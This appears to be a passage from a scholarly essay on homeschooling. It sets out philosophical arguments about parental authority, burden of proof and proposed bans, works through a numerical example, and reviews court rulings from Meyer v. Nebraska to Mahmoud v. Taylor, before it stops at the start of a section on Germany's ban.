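Galston's position on Hannah is less permissive than it first appears. He insists on a right to leave one's community, and in the 1995 article he lists what makes that right meaningful. A person must know of other ways to live, be able to assess them, be free of brainwashing, and be fit to take part in at least one of them. Hannah can read and hold a job, but she knows almost nothing about how other people live. Galston's conditions come close to Reich's minimalist autonomy, even though he begins by refusing to make autonomy the state's goal. In practice, he differs from Reich by starting with a presumption in favor of the family, so the state needs a reason to act in each kind of case. A reviewer, in a piece also titled *Liberal Pluralism*, sees a similar problem in the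 theory. If the state must justify its principles to every citizen, it already seems to favor giving reasons over appealing to faith.

In *Tolerance and Liberty*, Farris (2013) is more hostile to any required teaching of tolerance. Michael Farris, a lawyer with the Home School Legal Defense Association, argued *Mozert* against the school board in the Sixth Circuit. He and his wife taught their children that all religions except Christianity are in error, and he estimates that about two-thirds of American homeschooling families share his basic convictions. He mainly criticizes Catherine Ross, a law professor who argues that a tolerant society need not let homeschoolers teach their children hostility to difference, at least during the hours they count as schooling. Farris calls this intolerance in the name of tolerance, and cites the Supreme Court's 1943 ruling that no official may prescribe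 what is orthodox in matters of opinion.

Farris has a strong case against a rule that would stop parents from calling other religions false, because it would demand what Lively called religious tolerance, which even public schools may not teach. His case is weaker against a lesson on other people's equal rights. The 1943 ruling concerned pupils whose school had ordered them to salute the flag, whereas learning that Muslims or atheists have the same legal rights as Christians does not require a child to profess anything. Ross's proposal also has a practical defect, predicted by Kunzman's account of homeschooling, because no one can say when the schooling hours end if a family's lessons and dinner conversations run together.

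### Does regulation weaken civil society?

Glanzer, a critic of Reich, thinks the regulation itself could endanger democracy. A democracy needs a civil society, meaning families, churches and associations that operate independently of the state, and he thinks Reich underestimates how readily governments use regulation to weaken it. He points out that China, Vietnam, Cuba, Saudi Arabia and Iran outlawed home and private schooling, and that homeschooling emerged in countries such as Poland, Romania and Ukraine as they became democratic.

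The comparison shows that authoritarian governments dislike rivals in education, but it is little help in judging registration or an annual test. Dictatorships restrict many things that democracies also regulate. Germany forbids homeschooling and Sweden nearly does, yet both have many churches, parties and voluntary associations. Glanzer's worry is more plausible for curriculum review, because an official then judges what a family teaches. He gives no example of a democracy that introduced a register and went on to suppress independent groups.

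Glanzer has a better argument about what the state may demand of future citizens. Immigrants who apply for American citizenship must know English and some history and government, show good moral character, and be attached to the principles of the Constitution. The immigration service doesn't test whether they examine their beliefs critically. Glanzer suggests that if the country does not require this kind of autonomy of adults who ask to join it, it has little basis for requiring it of homeschooled children. But the comparison also weakens his case against testing, because it gives the state a modest and widely accepted list of things to test, including civic knowledge. Glanzer would exempt most homeschooled children from testing unless the state could first justify it.

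### A political reason to stay home

Glanzer also cites a review of nine interview studies in which homeschooling parents described schools as places that reward passive conformity. Dill and Elliot studied whether such parents see themselves as abandoning public life. Between 2013 and 2016, researchers conducted 62 interviews with 35 families in 11 states, usually speaking to one parent and at least one child of high school age. They recruited families through the email lists of homeschooling groups and chose among the volunteers to get a varied sample, but it was still fairly uniform. Twenty-eight of the 35 families were white and non-Hispanic, 24 attended religious services at least weekly, 20 were Republican, and 14 had household incomes of $100,000 or more.

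Religious and secular parents alike complained that schools taught children to copy their peers and care about clothes and phones, while home gave them room to think for themselves. One mother, a professor of education, said her children met more real diversity than schoolchildren do because they spent time with toddlers and the very old. Another recalled a newspaper photograph of homecoming queens who all had straight blonde hair. Dill and Elliot recognize that such parents may be exchanging one kind of conformity for another. A teenager who had attended public school until high school told them that homeschooling had fewer influences, but the one he had was "considerably more powerful".

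Dill and Elliot interpret these answers using the work of the political theorist Hannah Arendt. She distinguished the private household, which meets the needs of life, from the public realm, where people appear before one another to speak and act. She feared that modern society was dissolving both into a mass of people who consumed and behaved alike. She described thinking as a silent conversation with oneself, which happens in private but can matter politically when everyone else is going along with the crowd. She came to see its importance while watching the 1961 trial of the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann, who struck her as a man who did not think. Dill and Elliot conclude that some homeschoolers use the home to protect this kind of thinking. They call the result a "private voice" and offer it as an answer to Lubienski, since a family may leave a school to make an argument about what the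 public needs.

The answer is only partly convincing, because for Arendt politics takes place among other people. A family's criticism of its local school doesn't help the school if the teachers and other parents never hear it. Dill and Elliot also draw on Arendt's claim that children are natural conformists. That claim comes from *Reflections on Little Rock* (1959), which opposed federal enforcement of school desegregation. Her critics thought she had put parents' choice of their children's company ahead of Black children's claim to equal schooling. The same conflict arises whenever a family's reasons for leaving a common school affect who remains in it.

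Dill and Elliot acknowledge that their sample does not represent homeschoolers in general and that parents who enjoy explaining their views were more likely to volunteer. A family as closed as Hannah's would probably not have been on the email list. The interviews record how families describe themselves, and some of their descriptions of public schools came from hearsay. The study also did not compare these teenagers with schoolchildren, whose parents might also say that they want independent thinkers. It does show that a political reason for homeschooling exists and that people with quite different outlooks share it. One student, Martha Billings, led a local chapter of Generation Joshua, the civic education arm of the Home School Legal Defense Association, and organized debates between candidates in local elections because she wanted voters to be better informed.

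## Parental authority, the burden of proof and the case for a ban

Parents who keep a child out of school, whatever their reasons, have to explain why the decision belongs to them. If their authority over the child's education precedes government, officials need a reason to interfere, but officials may ask parents to show that the child is benefiting if the law grants that authority for the child's sake. This disagreement about the source of parental authority is partly why people dispute who should bear the burden of proof.

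### Where parents get their authority

Melissa Moschella, a philosopher in the natural-law tradition, holds that parental authority precedes the state. In *To Whom Do Children Belong?* (2016), she argues that parents have a close and lifelong relationship with their child and owe her a kind of care that nobody else can give. Education is part of that care because it forms the child's judgment and character, so parents need the authority to direct it. On this view, the state may step in when parents abuse or neglect a child, but not merely because officials believe they would choose better lessons.

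James Dwyer, a law professor at William & Mary, takes nearly the opposite view. He has argued that the law should abolish parental rights, because nobody has a right to control another person's life, even a child's, for his own benefit. Parents would still make most decisions, but only because that arrangement usually serves the child. Dwyer applied this view in *Homeschooling: The History and Philosophy of a Controversial Practice* (2019), written with the historian Shawn Peters. They argue that the state is involved in every child's life from birth, since the law decides whom to recognize as her parents, so the only remaining question is how much control the state should give them.

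This claim alarmed Bayer and Favelo, whose hostile *A Book Review of Homeschooling* (2020) appeared in the journal of Brian Ray's National Home Education Research Institute. They reply that a family is a natural community with claims on its members, and that Dwyer and Peters ignore the difference between birth, which needs no official, and adoption, which is a legal act. The reply has some force, because a registrar who records a birth doesn't create the relationship. But a natural tie doesn't determine how far a parent's authority extends. Moschella derives that authority from a duty to the child, so on that view parents who teach their daughter nothing undermine their own claim. Both sides therefore accept that the child's interests limit what parents may do, and they differ mainly about who should have the benefit of the doubt.

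Dwyer and Peters's position has some historical support. In their account, as Emily Wenneborg (2019) summarizes it in a review for Educational Theory, colonial Americans thought parents had a duty to God and the state to educate their children, and the authorities could enforce it. People began to speak of a parental right to resist the state only toward the end of the nineteenth century. This history makes it harder to describe regulation as a modern intrusion on an old American freedom, but it does not refute Moschella, because a right can exist before anyone names it.

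Although Dwyer thinks parents have no rights of their own, he and Peters do not want to ban homeschooling. They think that, whatever one's view of a good education, someone could design homeschooling that is better than the local school, and someone else could homeschool very badly. They also think a child's right to remain undisturbed in her own home is more basic than her right to an education. They consider a ban unnecessary for protecting children because the state can identify grossly neglectful parents and stop them from homeschooling.

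Dwyer and Peters would require parents to have a high school diploma or its equivalent and to show that they can teach the child. A school district employee, ideally a former homeschooler, would meet the family perhaps twice a year to look at the child's work and interview her. Part-time school attendance could replace these meetings, and a child who fell behind would get extra help in proportion to the problem. Dwyer and Peters doubt that American legislatures would pass any of this. As more realistic steps, they suggest paying parents who agree to such conditions and organizing advocates for homeschooled children.

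Wenneborg admires Dwyer and Peters's attention to the child but objects that they describe parents realistically and idealize officials. A district may not find an assessor who is knowledgeable, supportive and willing to work for it. Dwyer and Peters admit this in passing, but their policy still depends on such assessors. This is a good objection, though a legislature could partly meet it by giving assessors a few narrow questions to answer and letting families appeal.

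Wenneborg also asks why a state that cannot judge which theology is true should judge a child's best interests, and she would rather leave more of the correcting to homeschooling communities. This is less convincing. An official can tell that a ten-year-old cannot read without judging any theology, and Wenneborg agrees that somebody must be able to recognize gross neglect. A community may also be slow to correct a family that joined because it already shared the community's views.

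### Liberty as the starting point

In *Restricted Liberty, Parental Choice and Homeschooling*, Merry and Karsten (2010) take a position between Moschella and Dwyer. They begin with the parents' liberty and require the state to justify any restriction by pointing to harm to others or to the facts of a particular case. But they also give weight to the child's future liberty, and they think neither parents nor the state should hold all the authority over her education.

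Merry and Karsten test this position on the Netherlands, where the constitution protects freedom of education and entitles public and private schools to equal funding. About 70 percent of Dutch parents used privately run schools that the government paid for and regulated, yet fewer than 250 children were learning at home in 2006–07. A 1969 law exempted parents whose convictions conflicted with the outlook of the available schools, but not those who disliked the teaching methods. Nobody checked on the few children with exemptions. They conclude that freedom of education had mostly become the freedom of school boards to run schools, and that parents who found no suitable school were treated with suspicion.

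Merry and Karsten reject the general arguments against homeschooling. They don't accept that it increases inequality by giving homeschooled children more attention, because children with attentive parents have the same advantage when they go to school. They also reject the claim that it divides society, because they find no convincing evidence that attending school together makes a society more cohesive. They answer the concern about autonomy by pointing out that parents of all kinds choose neighborhoods, clubs and friends that reinforce their own values, and few people worry about that. In their view, critics often compare the hypothetical failures of homeschooling with an idealized public school.

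Merry and Karsten conclude that officials should decide each case on evidence, which "entails some form of oversight". Without oversight, a government may never get that evidence. They suggest that a country as small as the Netherlands could try periodic home inspections, which Dutch homeschooling families did not seem to oppose. Their position is consistent only if checking on a family counts as a much smaller restriction than stopping it from homeschooling. Many parents would agree that it does, but King, the homeschooling father who denies that a child has educational interests apart from her parents', probably would not, because he objects to the supervision itself.

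### Glanzer and Reich on who must prove what

Two years before Merry and Karsten wrote, Glanzer and Reich argued over the same problem in Educational Theory. Reich had placed the burden of proof on parents because a state that presumed homeschooling satisfactory would need "difficult and intrusive means" to show otherwise. Glanzer answers that this reasoning justifies far more than Reich wants. Proving that parents do not feed or love their children is also difficult and intrusive, so the state could demand monthly reports on meals and affection from every household. Under child-welfare law, officials must have a reason before they intervene, and Glanzer wants the same rule for education. Under that rule, a neighbor who says a child is learning nothing should bring proof that could convince a jury, and the jury should use tests the community already accepts.

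Glanzer thinks a state can generally justify regulating homeschooling in three ways. It can show by a clear measure that most homeschooled children are failing, that a particular required method works best, or that public schools do better. Reich had shown none of these, and his book even cited studies in which homeschooled children often scored higher. Glanzer accepts tests for children in publicly funded classes only because taxpayers are entitled to know what they pay for. He also holds public schools to the standard he sets for parents, and thinks a child whose school fails to teach her basic skills deserves a way to leave.

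Reich rejects the comparison with child welfare because he thinks teaching and parenting are different tasks with different justifications. Parents may supervise their child's upbringing because they have a duty to look after her and because families need intimacy. Compulsory education rests on society's interest in capable citizens and the child's interest in autonomy. A mother who teaches her son algebra takes on a second job, and her privacy as a parent does not automatically extend to it. Asking her to show that she can do it is not an accusation, because the state also regulates schools whose teachers are kind and competent. Reich calls providing formal education a privilege rather than a right, and notes that even *Pierce* and *Yoder*, the Supreme Court rulings that parents' advocates cite most often, allow reasonable regulation of schooling.

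Kunzman argues in *Education, Schooling, and Children's Rights* that lessons and family life run together in a homeschooling household, which makes Reich's distinction hard to apply. This overlap counts against rules about hours or lessons, but it is only a weak objection to a test of basic skills, which Kunzman himself favors.

Glanzer's comparison has another weakness. Child-welfare officials can wait for evidence partly because other people see most children, and a teacher or doctor may notice that a girl is hungry or bruised. It is harder to notice that she cannot read, and if she learns at home, the person most likely to notice is the parent who is teaching her. Child-welfare law also imposes some duties on everyone, such as registering a birth, without requiring any suspicion of wrongdoing. A register of homeschooled children would fit Glanzer's model better than he allows.

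Glanzer wants the state to rely on standards that citizens share, but he also gives his opponents some evidence in a footnote. He cites a 1999 Phi Delta Kappa/Gallup poll in which 92 percent of respondents said homeschoolers should take every state and national test that public school students must take. He can therefore hardly object that people disagree about testing homeschoolers, though he could answer that a popular test may still be unnecessary.

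Reich's last argument is that the lack of evidence is a reason to regulate. In 2008, ten states did not require parents to register, and existing studies relied on volunteers, so parents who expected a poor score could stay out. Glanzer asks the state to prove that homeschoolers are failing, but he opposes the general registration and testing that could prove it. Reich would require both to get the evidence.

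The argument is stronger for registration than for annual tests. With a register, a government could learn how homeschooled children do on average by testing a random sample every few years. A yearly test of every child is meant to find individual children who are not learning. It needs a separate defense because every family has to take part, including those doing well.

### Weighing the two kinds of mistake

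Suppose that 1,000 families each homeschool one child, and that 50 of them fail to teach the child to read or calculate. Assume that officials who act only on complaints find 10 of the 50 and never investigate a family that is teaching well. A yearly assessment finds 40 of the 50, but it also wrongly flags 2 percent of the other 950 families, which is 19. Officials would then investigate 59 families, about a third of which had done nothing wrong.

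The assessment finds 30 more failing children than complaints do, but it also raises 19 false alarms. Let M be the harm of missing a failing child and F the harm of wrongly flagging a family. The total harm is 40M with complaints alone and 10M + 19F with the assessment. The assessment is therefore better if 30M is greater than 19F, that is, if a false alarm is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a missed child. If a flag only leads to a second test, almost anyone would agree that F is below that limit. If a flag sends a well-taught child to school against her will, F is much larger, and a person who cares most about the family's freedom might put it above 1.6M.

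This calculation leaves out the burden on the other families, who all have to take the assessment. If the burden is B per family, the assessment is better only when 30M is greater than 19F + 1,000B. Suppose a false alarm is a tenth as bad as a missed child. Then B must be less than about one thirty-sixth of M. An hour-long reading test could well meet that condition, but a detailed portfolio and an unfriendly official might not. Someone who thinks any state supervision violates a parent's rights would say that B is large even for the hour-long test, and so could accept every number in the example and still prefer to rely on complaints.

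The number of failing families matters too. If only 5 of the 1,000 fail their child and the detection rates stay the same, complaints find one child and the assessment finds four. But the assessment also wrongly flags about 20 families, so roughly five out of six flagged families are teaching well. The assessment is then better than relying on complaints only if a false alarm is less than about 0.15 times as bad as a missed child. Nobody knows whether the real number of failing families is closer to 5 or 50 per 1,000, which is a good reason to test a random sample before requiring a yearly assessment of everyone.

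### Bartholet's presumptive ban

Harvard law professor Elizabeth Bartholet thinks that even a yearly assessment would leave too many children unprotected. She makes the full case for a presumptive ban in *Homeschooling: Parent Rights Absolutism vs. Child Rights to Education & Protection* (2020). She argues that children have a right to an "open future", meaning enough exposure to other views and ways of life to choose their own, and she thinks many homeschooling parents intend to prevent this. She also worries that a child at home has no teacher to report signs of abuse.

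Her proposed exceptions would include young athletes and artists whose careers need a flexible schedule, and children whose local schools cannot protect them from bullying or racism or provide for a disability. Parents could also qualify by showing that they would teach significantly better than the public school. They would have to justify the exception every year, and would need a high school diploma to teach younger children and normally a bachelor's degree to teach older ones. School authorities would approve the curriculum, test the child at least once a year, check the adults in the household for criminal or child-protection records, and visit the home at least twice a year. The child would still attend some classes and activities at school, including civic education.

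Reich's combination of curriculum review and testing would not satisfy Bartholet, because parents who want to isolate a child can do so whatever curriculum they submit and however well the child scores. She also thinks courts would object if officials had to decide which families' beliefs were too extreme, since this would entangle the government in religion. She draws on the legal scholar Ira Lupu, who proposed that parents should not be their child's only teachers. Lupu compares this to the constitutional separation of powers, because dividing authority over a child protects the child from domination by any one adult.

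Bartholet's exceptions create the same difficulty. She would make parents prove that their plan exposes the child to varied views and values, so an official would still have to judge the household's outlook. Lupu's proposal avoids this by having every homeschooled child spend a few hours a week with a teacher her parents did not choose, so nobody has to decide whether the parents are too religious. This requirement may be the most useful part of Bartholet's plan, and a state could adopt it without a ban.

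Bartholet acknowledges that many parents have good reasons to homeschool, that many public schools have serious problems, and that officials would refuse some families who deserve permission. She would reduce wrongful refusals by letting parents appeal or by giving the decision to an authority above the local district. She thinks the remaining harm is limited because most children "will do all right in public schools", and their parents can teach them at home outside school hours. She cites Dwyer and Peters's estimate that seven-hour school days would take up less than a quarter of a child's waking hours in a year.

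The invented example shows how much her argument depends on this claim. A complete ban would reach all 50 failing children but also move 950 well-taught ones into school. Compared with a yearly assessment that sends every flagged child to school, the ban would reach 10 more failing children and move 931 more well-taught ones. Leaving aside the burden of testing, it is the better rule only if the harm of moving a well-taught child is less than about one ninety-third of the harm of missing a failing one. If exceptions let half the families who teach well continue, and none of the others, the threshold rises to about one forty-sixth. Both figures assume that school will teach the failing children successfully, which some schools would not.

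Bartholet would probably reply that 50 is too low, because she would count a family as failing if its child reads well but has met only one way of life. If several hundred of the 1,000 families were failing in this way, a ban would look much better. So she and Glanzer disagree about what homeschooling must provide as well as how to weigh mistakes.

Her proposal caused an uproar. Quillette's *The Fight over Alternative Education* (2020) reported that she and Dwyer had planned to sponsor an invitation-only law school conference on homeschooling that June, with mostly critical speakers, but the pandemic postponed it. Education Next's *Harvard Law Professor's Attack on Homeschooling* accused her of contradicting herself, because she calls homeschooling unregulated but lists many regulations that courts have upheld, including prior approval and home visits. The charge is weaker than it looks,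 because a court may decide that a state can require home visits even if no legislature chooses to. Still, "unregulated" is an exaggeration for states that require certain subjects or tests.

Bayer and Favelo give a better reply in their criticism of Dwyer and Peters. They argue that a few parents who abuse their children under the guise of homeschooling do not show that all homeschooled children are in danger, just as abusive teachers do not show that all schoolchildren are. Bartholet uses Tara Westover's memoir *Educated*, about a violent home where the children received almost no schooling, to show what the present rules permit, but she acknowledges that there is no way to know how many children grow up like this. The example is a good reason to find out which children are at home and to see them occasionally, but it does not show that most families should have to ask permission to homeschool.

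Bartholet soon put her position more mildly. After hundreds of comments and questions, she wrote in *Elizabeth Bartholet Statement on Homeschooling* that she was "not in favor of a ban" but supported regulation. She said that many homeschooling parents do a fine job, that many teach far better than the public schools available to them, and that relatively few abuse or neglect their children. Her concern was a "significant subset" of children at serious risk.

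It is unclear how far Bartholet had changed her mind. She still directed readers to her law review article as the most detailed version of her views, so she may have thought that a presumption with exceptions was never a ban. But under ordinary regulation, parents may homeschool unless officials find a problem, whereas under a presumptive ban, children go to school unless their parents win an exception. She did not specify in the statement which she wanted.

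### A case against the home school from three theories

Merry and Karsten remarked in 2010 that even the sharpest critics of homeschooling did not argue for abolishing it. *Your home is not a school* (2025) comes closer to a case for abolition, on different grounds from Bartholet's. The article, by Sonia Maria Pavel of MIT and Jeremy Kingston Cynamon of the University of Georgia, appeared online in April 2025 and in print in 2026 in *Politics, Philosophy & Economics*. Pavel and Cynamon want philosophers to start with what education is for. Liberals want it to develop a child's autonomy, conservatives want it to form her as a member of a cultural community, and democratic theorists want it to prepare her as a citizen. Pavel and Cynamon argue that there are reasons to doubt homeschooling can achieve any of these aims, and that each group therefore has its own reason to oppose it as an institutional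 alternative to school.

This approach is attractive partly because it does not depend on who holds authority over children. Someone could agree with Moschella that parents have authority before the state does and still think that homeschooling is a poor way to use it. The argument also concerns homeschooling as a practice, so a defender can't defeat it just by pointing to one excellent family. Pavel and Cynamon also start with the aims of education, which the dispute over the burden of proof leaves open. Deciding who must prove that a child's education has failed requires saying what would count as failure.

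The liberal and democratic aims are close to those of Reich and Gutmann. A household alone is a poor place to pursue either, though outside classes and clubs can help.

The conservative reason is the weakest of the three. Its best version is probably that a child joins a culture through elders, ceremonies, institutions and other children, and two parents cannot supply all of these. This is a reasonable objection to homeschooling in an isolated family. But most American homeschooled children also learn from people other than their parents, and most of the families Dill and Elliot interviewed went to religious services every week. A child in such a family may take part in her community's life more often than she would if she went to school.

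A conservative parent also has to compare homeschooling with the school her child would actually attend. If she is a devout Pentecostal and the only affordable school is a secular public one, her daughter may learn less of the family's tradition there than at home. Merry and Karsten's complaint about idealized schools applies here too. The conservative reason is stronger in a country like the Netherlands, where the government funds schools of many outlooks and a family has a good chance of finding one that shares its own. In most American districts, a religious family must pay private tuition for such a school.

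Even if all three reasons hold, they do not establish that the state should forbid homeschooling. Wenneborg criticizes Dwyer and Peters for neglecting a similar distinction between believing that a certain kind of homeschooling is bad and believing that the law should prohibit it. Opponents would also have to show that children would be better off without the option, after counting the families who would lose something good. The three groups that Pavel and Cynamon bring together also want different schools, so they might agree on a ban but disagree about where to send the children. Liberals want children to meet rival ways of life, while conservatives want a school that passes on a particular one.

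## What courts have decided about state power over home education

Constitutions limit how far governments can act on philosophers' arguments against homeschooling. In the United States, the main limit is the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids states to deprive anyone of liberty without due process of law. Religious parents can also invoke the First Amendment, which protects the free exercise of religion. The Supreme Court has never ruled directly on homeschooling, so lawyers on both sides argue from cases about schools.

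### German lessons and Catholic schools

In 1919, soon after the war with Germany, Nebraska made it a crime for any school to teach a modern foreign language to a child who had not passed the eighth grade. A state court convicted a teacher at a Lutheran school for teaching a ten-year-old boy to read in German. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned the conviction in *Meyer v. Nebraska* (1923). The justices held that liberty includes the right to acquire useful knowledge, to marry and to bring up children, and that a state may not restrict that liberty arbitrarily. They sympathized with Nebraska's wish for a united people but saw no peacetime emergency that made knowing German harmful.

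The justices in *Meyer* also assumed that the only practical way to educate children was in schools run by specially qualified people. Parents who cite the case for a right to homeschool are therefore relying on judges who did not consider homeschooling a serious option. The Court added that nobody had questioned Nebraska's power to make children attend some school, or to require schools to teach in English.

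In 1922, Oregon voters passed a law requiring most children between eight and sixteen to attend public schools. A Catholic order that ran schools and a private military academy challenged the law before it took effect. In *Pierce v. Society of Sisters* (1925), the U.S. Supreme Court blocked it because it unreasonably interfered with parents' liberty to direct their children's upbringing and education. The Court wrote that a state has no general power to "standardize its children" by forcing them to accept instruction from public teachers only. It also noted that no one disputed the state's power to inspect and examine schools, teachers and pupils, to require all children to attend some school, and to insist on subjects essential to good citizenship.

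Under an exemption in the Oregon law, a parent could teach a child the usual subjects at home with written permission from the county superintendent, which lasted at most until the end of the school year. The child had to take an exam every three months, and the superintendent could order her into public school if she was not being properly taught. This was a milder form of the permission system Bartholet later proposed. The justices called the law's exemptions "not specially important here" and did not rule on them, since neither plaintiff was a parent teaching at home.

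Under *Pierce*, a state may not force every child into a public school. A homeschooling parent must also argue that the liberty to choose a child's teacher includes the liberty to teach the child themselves. Even a court that accepts this would probably let the state examine the child, because *Pierce* left states that power over schools. In an article on the two rulings, Dwyer (2025), who would abolish parental rights, warns that people who object to misuses of government power must also condemn the misuses whose results they like. The warning has some force because the Constitution does not mention parents or education, and the justices derived the right from the word "liberty".

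### How far the Amish exemption reaches

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972) gave religious parents more protection from state control. A county court had fined three Amish fathers $5 each for keeping children of 14 and 15 out of high school. Before the trial, their lawyer proposed a compromise already used in Pennsylvania, where Amish teenagers attended an Amish vocational school for three hours a week, worked at home under their parents the rest of the time, and kept a journal. The state superintendent rejected the plan because it was not "substantially equivalent" to school.

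The Court ruled for the fathers. Experts had testified, without contradiction, that high school would draw teenagers away from the community when they needed to learn its work and prepare for adult baptism, and could destroy the Amish church. For a religious claim like this, the Court required Wisconsin to show more than a reasonable purpose. The justices divided the burden of proof in a way that neither Glanzer nor Reich proposes. The Amish first had to show that their belief was sincere, that it governed their whole way of life and that their own training was adequate. After they had done so, Wisconsin had to explain in detail what harm an exemption would do.

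Chief Justice Burger tried to keep the exemption narrow. He wrote that the Court was not dealing with a group that had recently discovered a better way to raise children, and that "probably few other religious groups or sects" could make the same showing. A family that rejected modern life for philosophical reasons, as Thoreau did at Walden Pond, would have no claim under the religion clauses. Where parents assert only their general interest in a child's education, he wrote, a state may require the child to attend a public or private school that meets its standards until age 16. This reasoning counts heavily against secular homeschoolers who claim a constitutional right to teach their children at home.

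Justice White, who joined the majority, said he would see "a very different case" if the parents' religion had forbidden their children to attend any school or comply with any of the state's educational standards. That is close to the position of a religious family that homeschools from the first year and refuses all supervision. Justice Douglas dissented in part because only one of the three children, Frieda Yoder, had testified, and he thought a child who wanted to become a pianist or an astronaut should have a chance to say so. The majority replied that the state had never claimed the parents were acting against their children's wishes. The Court has therefore not decided what happens when a homeschooled fifteen-year-old asks to go to school.

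Lower courts mostly kept the exemption as narrow as Burger described it. They gained another reason to do so in 1990, when the Supreme Court held in *Employment Division v. Smith* that a neutral law that applies to everyone usually needs no special justification for burdening someone's religion. In *Combs v. Homer-Center School District* (2008), Pennsylvania families who homeschooled for religious reasons objected to keeping a log and submitting a portfolio of each child's work for review. A federal appeals court upheld the requirements because the families had not shown a threat to a whole community comparable to the one the Amish had proved. By contrast, Michigan's supreme court applied a strict test in *People v. DeJonge* (1993) and exempted parents with religious objections from a rule that homeschooled children must have a certified teacher. On the same day, it refused to apply that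 test for parents without a religious objection.

### Opting out of lessons

*Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025) broadened *Yoder*. The school board in Montgomery County, Maryland, had added storybooks with gay and transgender characters to its elementary English lessons. At first it told parents when teachers would use the books and let children leave the room, but it stopped doing so in 2023. Muslim, Catholic and Orthodox parents sued. The Supreme Court voted six to three to order the board to give these parents notice and excuse their children while the lawsuit continued.

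Justice Alito wrote for the majority that the government burdens parents' religion when it makes their children take part in lessons that pose "a very real threat of undermining" the faith the parents want to pass on. He took the phrase from *Yoder*, which he declined to treat as a special rule for the Amish. Because the burden was of the same kind as in *Yoder*, the board had to meet strict scrutiny even if its rule applied to everyone. That required a compelling interest and a policy closely fitted to it. The board failed this test partly because it already excused children from other lessons, such as sex education. Justice Sotomayor argued in dissent that meeting ideas one's parents reject is part of public education and that schools could not manage opt-outs from every lesson that parents object to.

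In *Mozert*, two judges answered a similar complaint by pointing out that families could leave for private schools or teach at home. The *Mahmoud* majority rejected that answer because private school is expensive, homeschooling usually means giving up a parent's income, and a state may not make a public benefit depend on accepting a religious burden. The ruling therefore treats homeschooling as a costly alternative that the state cannot push families into, but it does not recognize a right to homeschool.

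Still, the Maryland ruling probably strengthens religious homeschoolers' case against a required curriculum. If a state adopted Reich's proposal and made parents teach from materials that present other ways of life as equally good, a devout family could argue that the state was bringing into the home the kind of lesson it must excuse children from at school. The state could reasonably answer that the Maryland case involved young children and a teacher's authority, whereas a parent, like Hannah's mother in the imaginary example, is free to refute the required book.

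The argument is much weaker against the other instruments, because a register exposes a child to no ideas and a reading or arithmetic test exposes her to very few. A parent whose religion forbids any report to the government might still object, but that objection resembles the claim that failed in Pennsylvania more than the one that succeeded in Maryland. *Mahmoud* also rests on religion, so it does not help a family that homeschools because the local school is dull or violent.

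Two later orders suggest that the Court means to apply these principles beyond storybooks. In December 2025 it told a federal appeals court to reconsider, in light of *Mahmoud*, a challenge by Amish parents and schools to New York's vaccination requirement for pupils. In March 2026 its emergency order in *Mirabelli v. Bonta* temporarily sided with California parents who objected to school policies on withholding information about a child's gender identity. That order also drew on the general parental liberty recognized in *Pierce*, so it may eventually matter to secular parents. Neither order concerned what homeschoolers must teach or report.

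### Permission without a constitutional right

In 2008 a California appeals court briefly held that parents without a teaching credential could not homeschool. The case began in Los Angeles, where a juvenile court had taken a family's two youngest children under its supervision after their father physically abused older daughters. The children's lawyer asked the judge to send them to a school outside the home, where they would regularly see teachers who must report suspected abuse. The judge refused, believing that parents had a constitutional right to teach their children at home.

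In February the appeals court rejected that view. Alarcon notes in a law review article that the first opinion relied on two earlier cases about the exceptions to public school attendance. After a public outcry the judges agreed to rehear the case, and the governor, the state teachers' union, members of Congress and many homeschooling groups filed briefs. In the second opinion, *Jonathan L. v. Superior Court*, Croskey (2008) concluded for all three judges that California law did allow homeschooling, as a form of private school.

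The court based its reasoning on statutes. California had expressly permitted home teaching in 1903. In 1929 the legislature limited it to tutors with a state credential, and courts in 1953 and 1961 held that a home could not count as a private school. But later legislatures exempted parents who taught only their own children from some private school rules, such as criminal record checks. Croskey took this as evidence that lawmakers accepted home schools as private schools, and he interpreted the older law to allow them. This permission is less secure than a constitutional right because the legislature could withdraw it by passing a clearer statute.

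The judges decided only a narrow constitutional point, that a juvenile court may order a child under its supervision to attend school if her safety requires it. Such an order would survive even strict scrutiny, because protecting her is a compelling interest and sending her to school is less drastic than removing her from her parents. Croskey expressly left open whether California could prohibit homeschooling altogether. The juvenile court then had to reconsider the lawyer's request.

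At the end of the opinion, he observed that California had almost no oversight of homeschooling. A school district could check whether parents had filed an affidavit declaring a private school, but not whether they taught anything. He contrasted this with New York, where parents submit a teaching plan and quarterly reports. A child there who scores below the 33rd percentile goes on a remedial plan that can lead to the end of homeschooling after two years. He wrote that more clarity in California law "would be helpful" but did not order the legislature to provide it.

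### Whether a state must regulate

In *Education off the Grid* (2008), Kimberly Yuracko, a law professor at Northwestern University, argued that state constitutions require some regulation of homeschooling. They generally oblige the legislature to provide for education, and courts in several states have interpreted that duty as giving each child a claim to a basic minimum. In her view, a state that makes education compulsory and then accepts parents' teaching in place of school has handed part of its duty to them, so it must make sure that they meet the minimum. She also argued that the federal guarantee of equal protection forbids a state from knowingly letting parents give their daughters a much worse education than their sons.

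If she is right, a state such as California has violated its constitution by leaving homeschooling alone, and a child could in principle sue over it. Most legal argument in this field assumes instead that a state may choose whether to regulate. *Meyer* and *Pierce* support only that view, because they describe a power to regulate that nobody disputed and do not discuss any duty to use it.

One objection is that many state constitutions require the legislature to maintain a system of free public schools, and a state seems to meet that duty by offering every child a place. A family that declines the place has turned down the benefit, just as a family that pays for private school does. The equal protection argument faces a different difficulty, since that guarantee restricts governments, not parents. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the Supreme Court refused to hold officials responsible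 under the due process clause for a father's violence, although they had known that his son was in danger. If the federal Constitution does not generally require a state to protect a child from a beating at home, it is unlikely to require the state to protect a child from poor lessons there.

A further objection is practical, since judges would have to decide how much regulation is enough. If a court declared that a state with no rules had failed in its duty, it would then have to choose between a register, a yearly test and a home visit, with little guidance from the constitutional text.

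The wording objection is weaker if the right to a minimum education belongs to the child, since it is odd to say that a seven-year-old has declined that right because her parents did. Yuracko's argument is most persuasive in states whose courts have already recognized an individual right, and only for basic skills. Even there it has had little success. The California judges said that the state is responsible for educating all its children and has a compelling interest in doing so, and they found almost no oversight of homeschooling. These were the premises of her argument, but the judges still left the matter to the legislature.

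### The German ban in Strasbourg

Germany requires much more justification from parents who want to educate their children at home. The constitution places the whole school system under state supervision, and the laws of the federal states require children to attend a public school or an approved private one. These laws allow exceptions for reasons such as illness, but not for parents' beliefs about education. Families who lose in German courts can complain to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which applies the European Convention on Human Rights in the countries that have accepted it.

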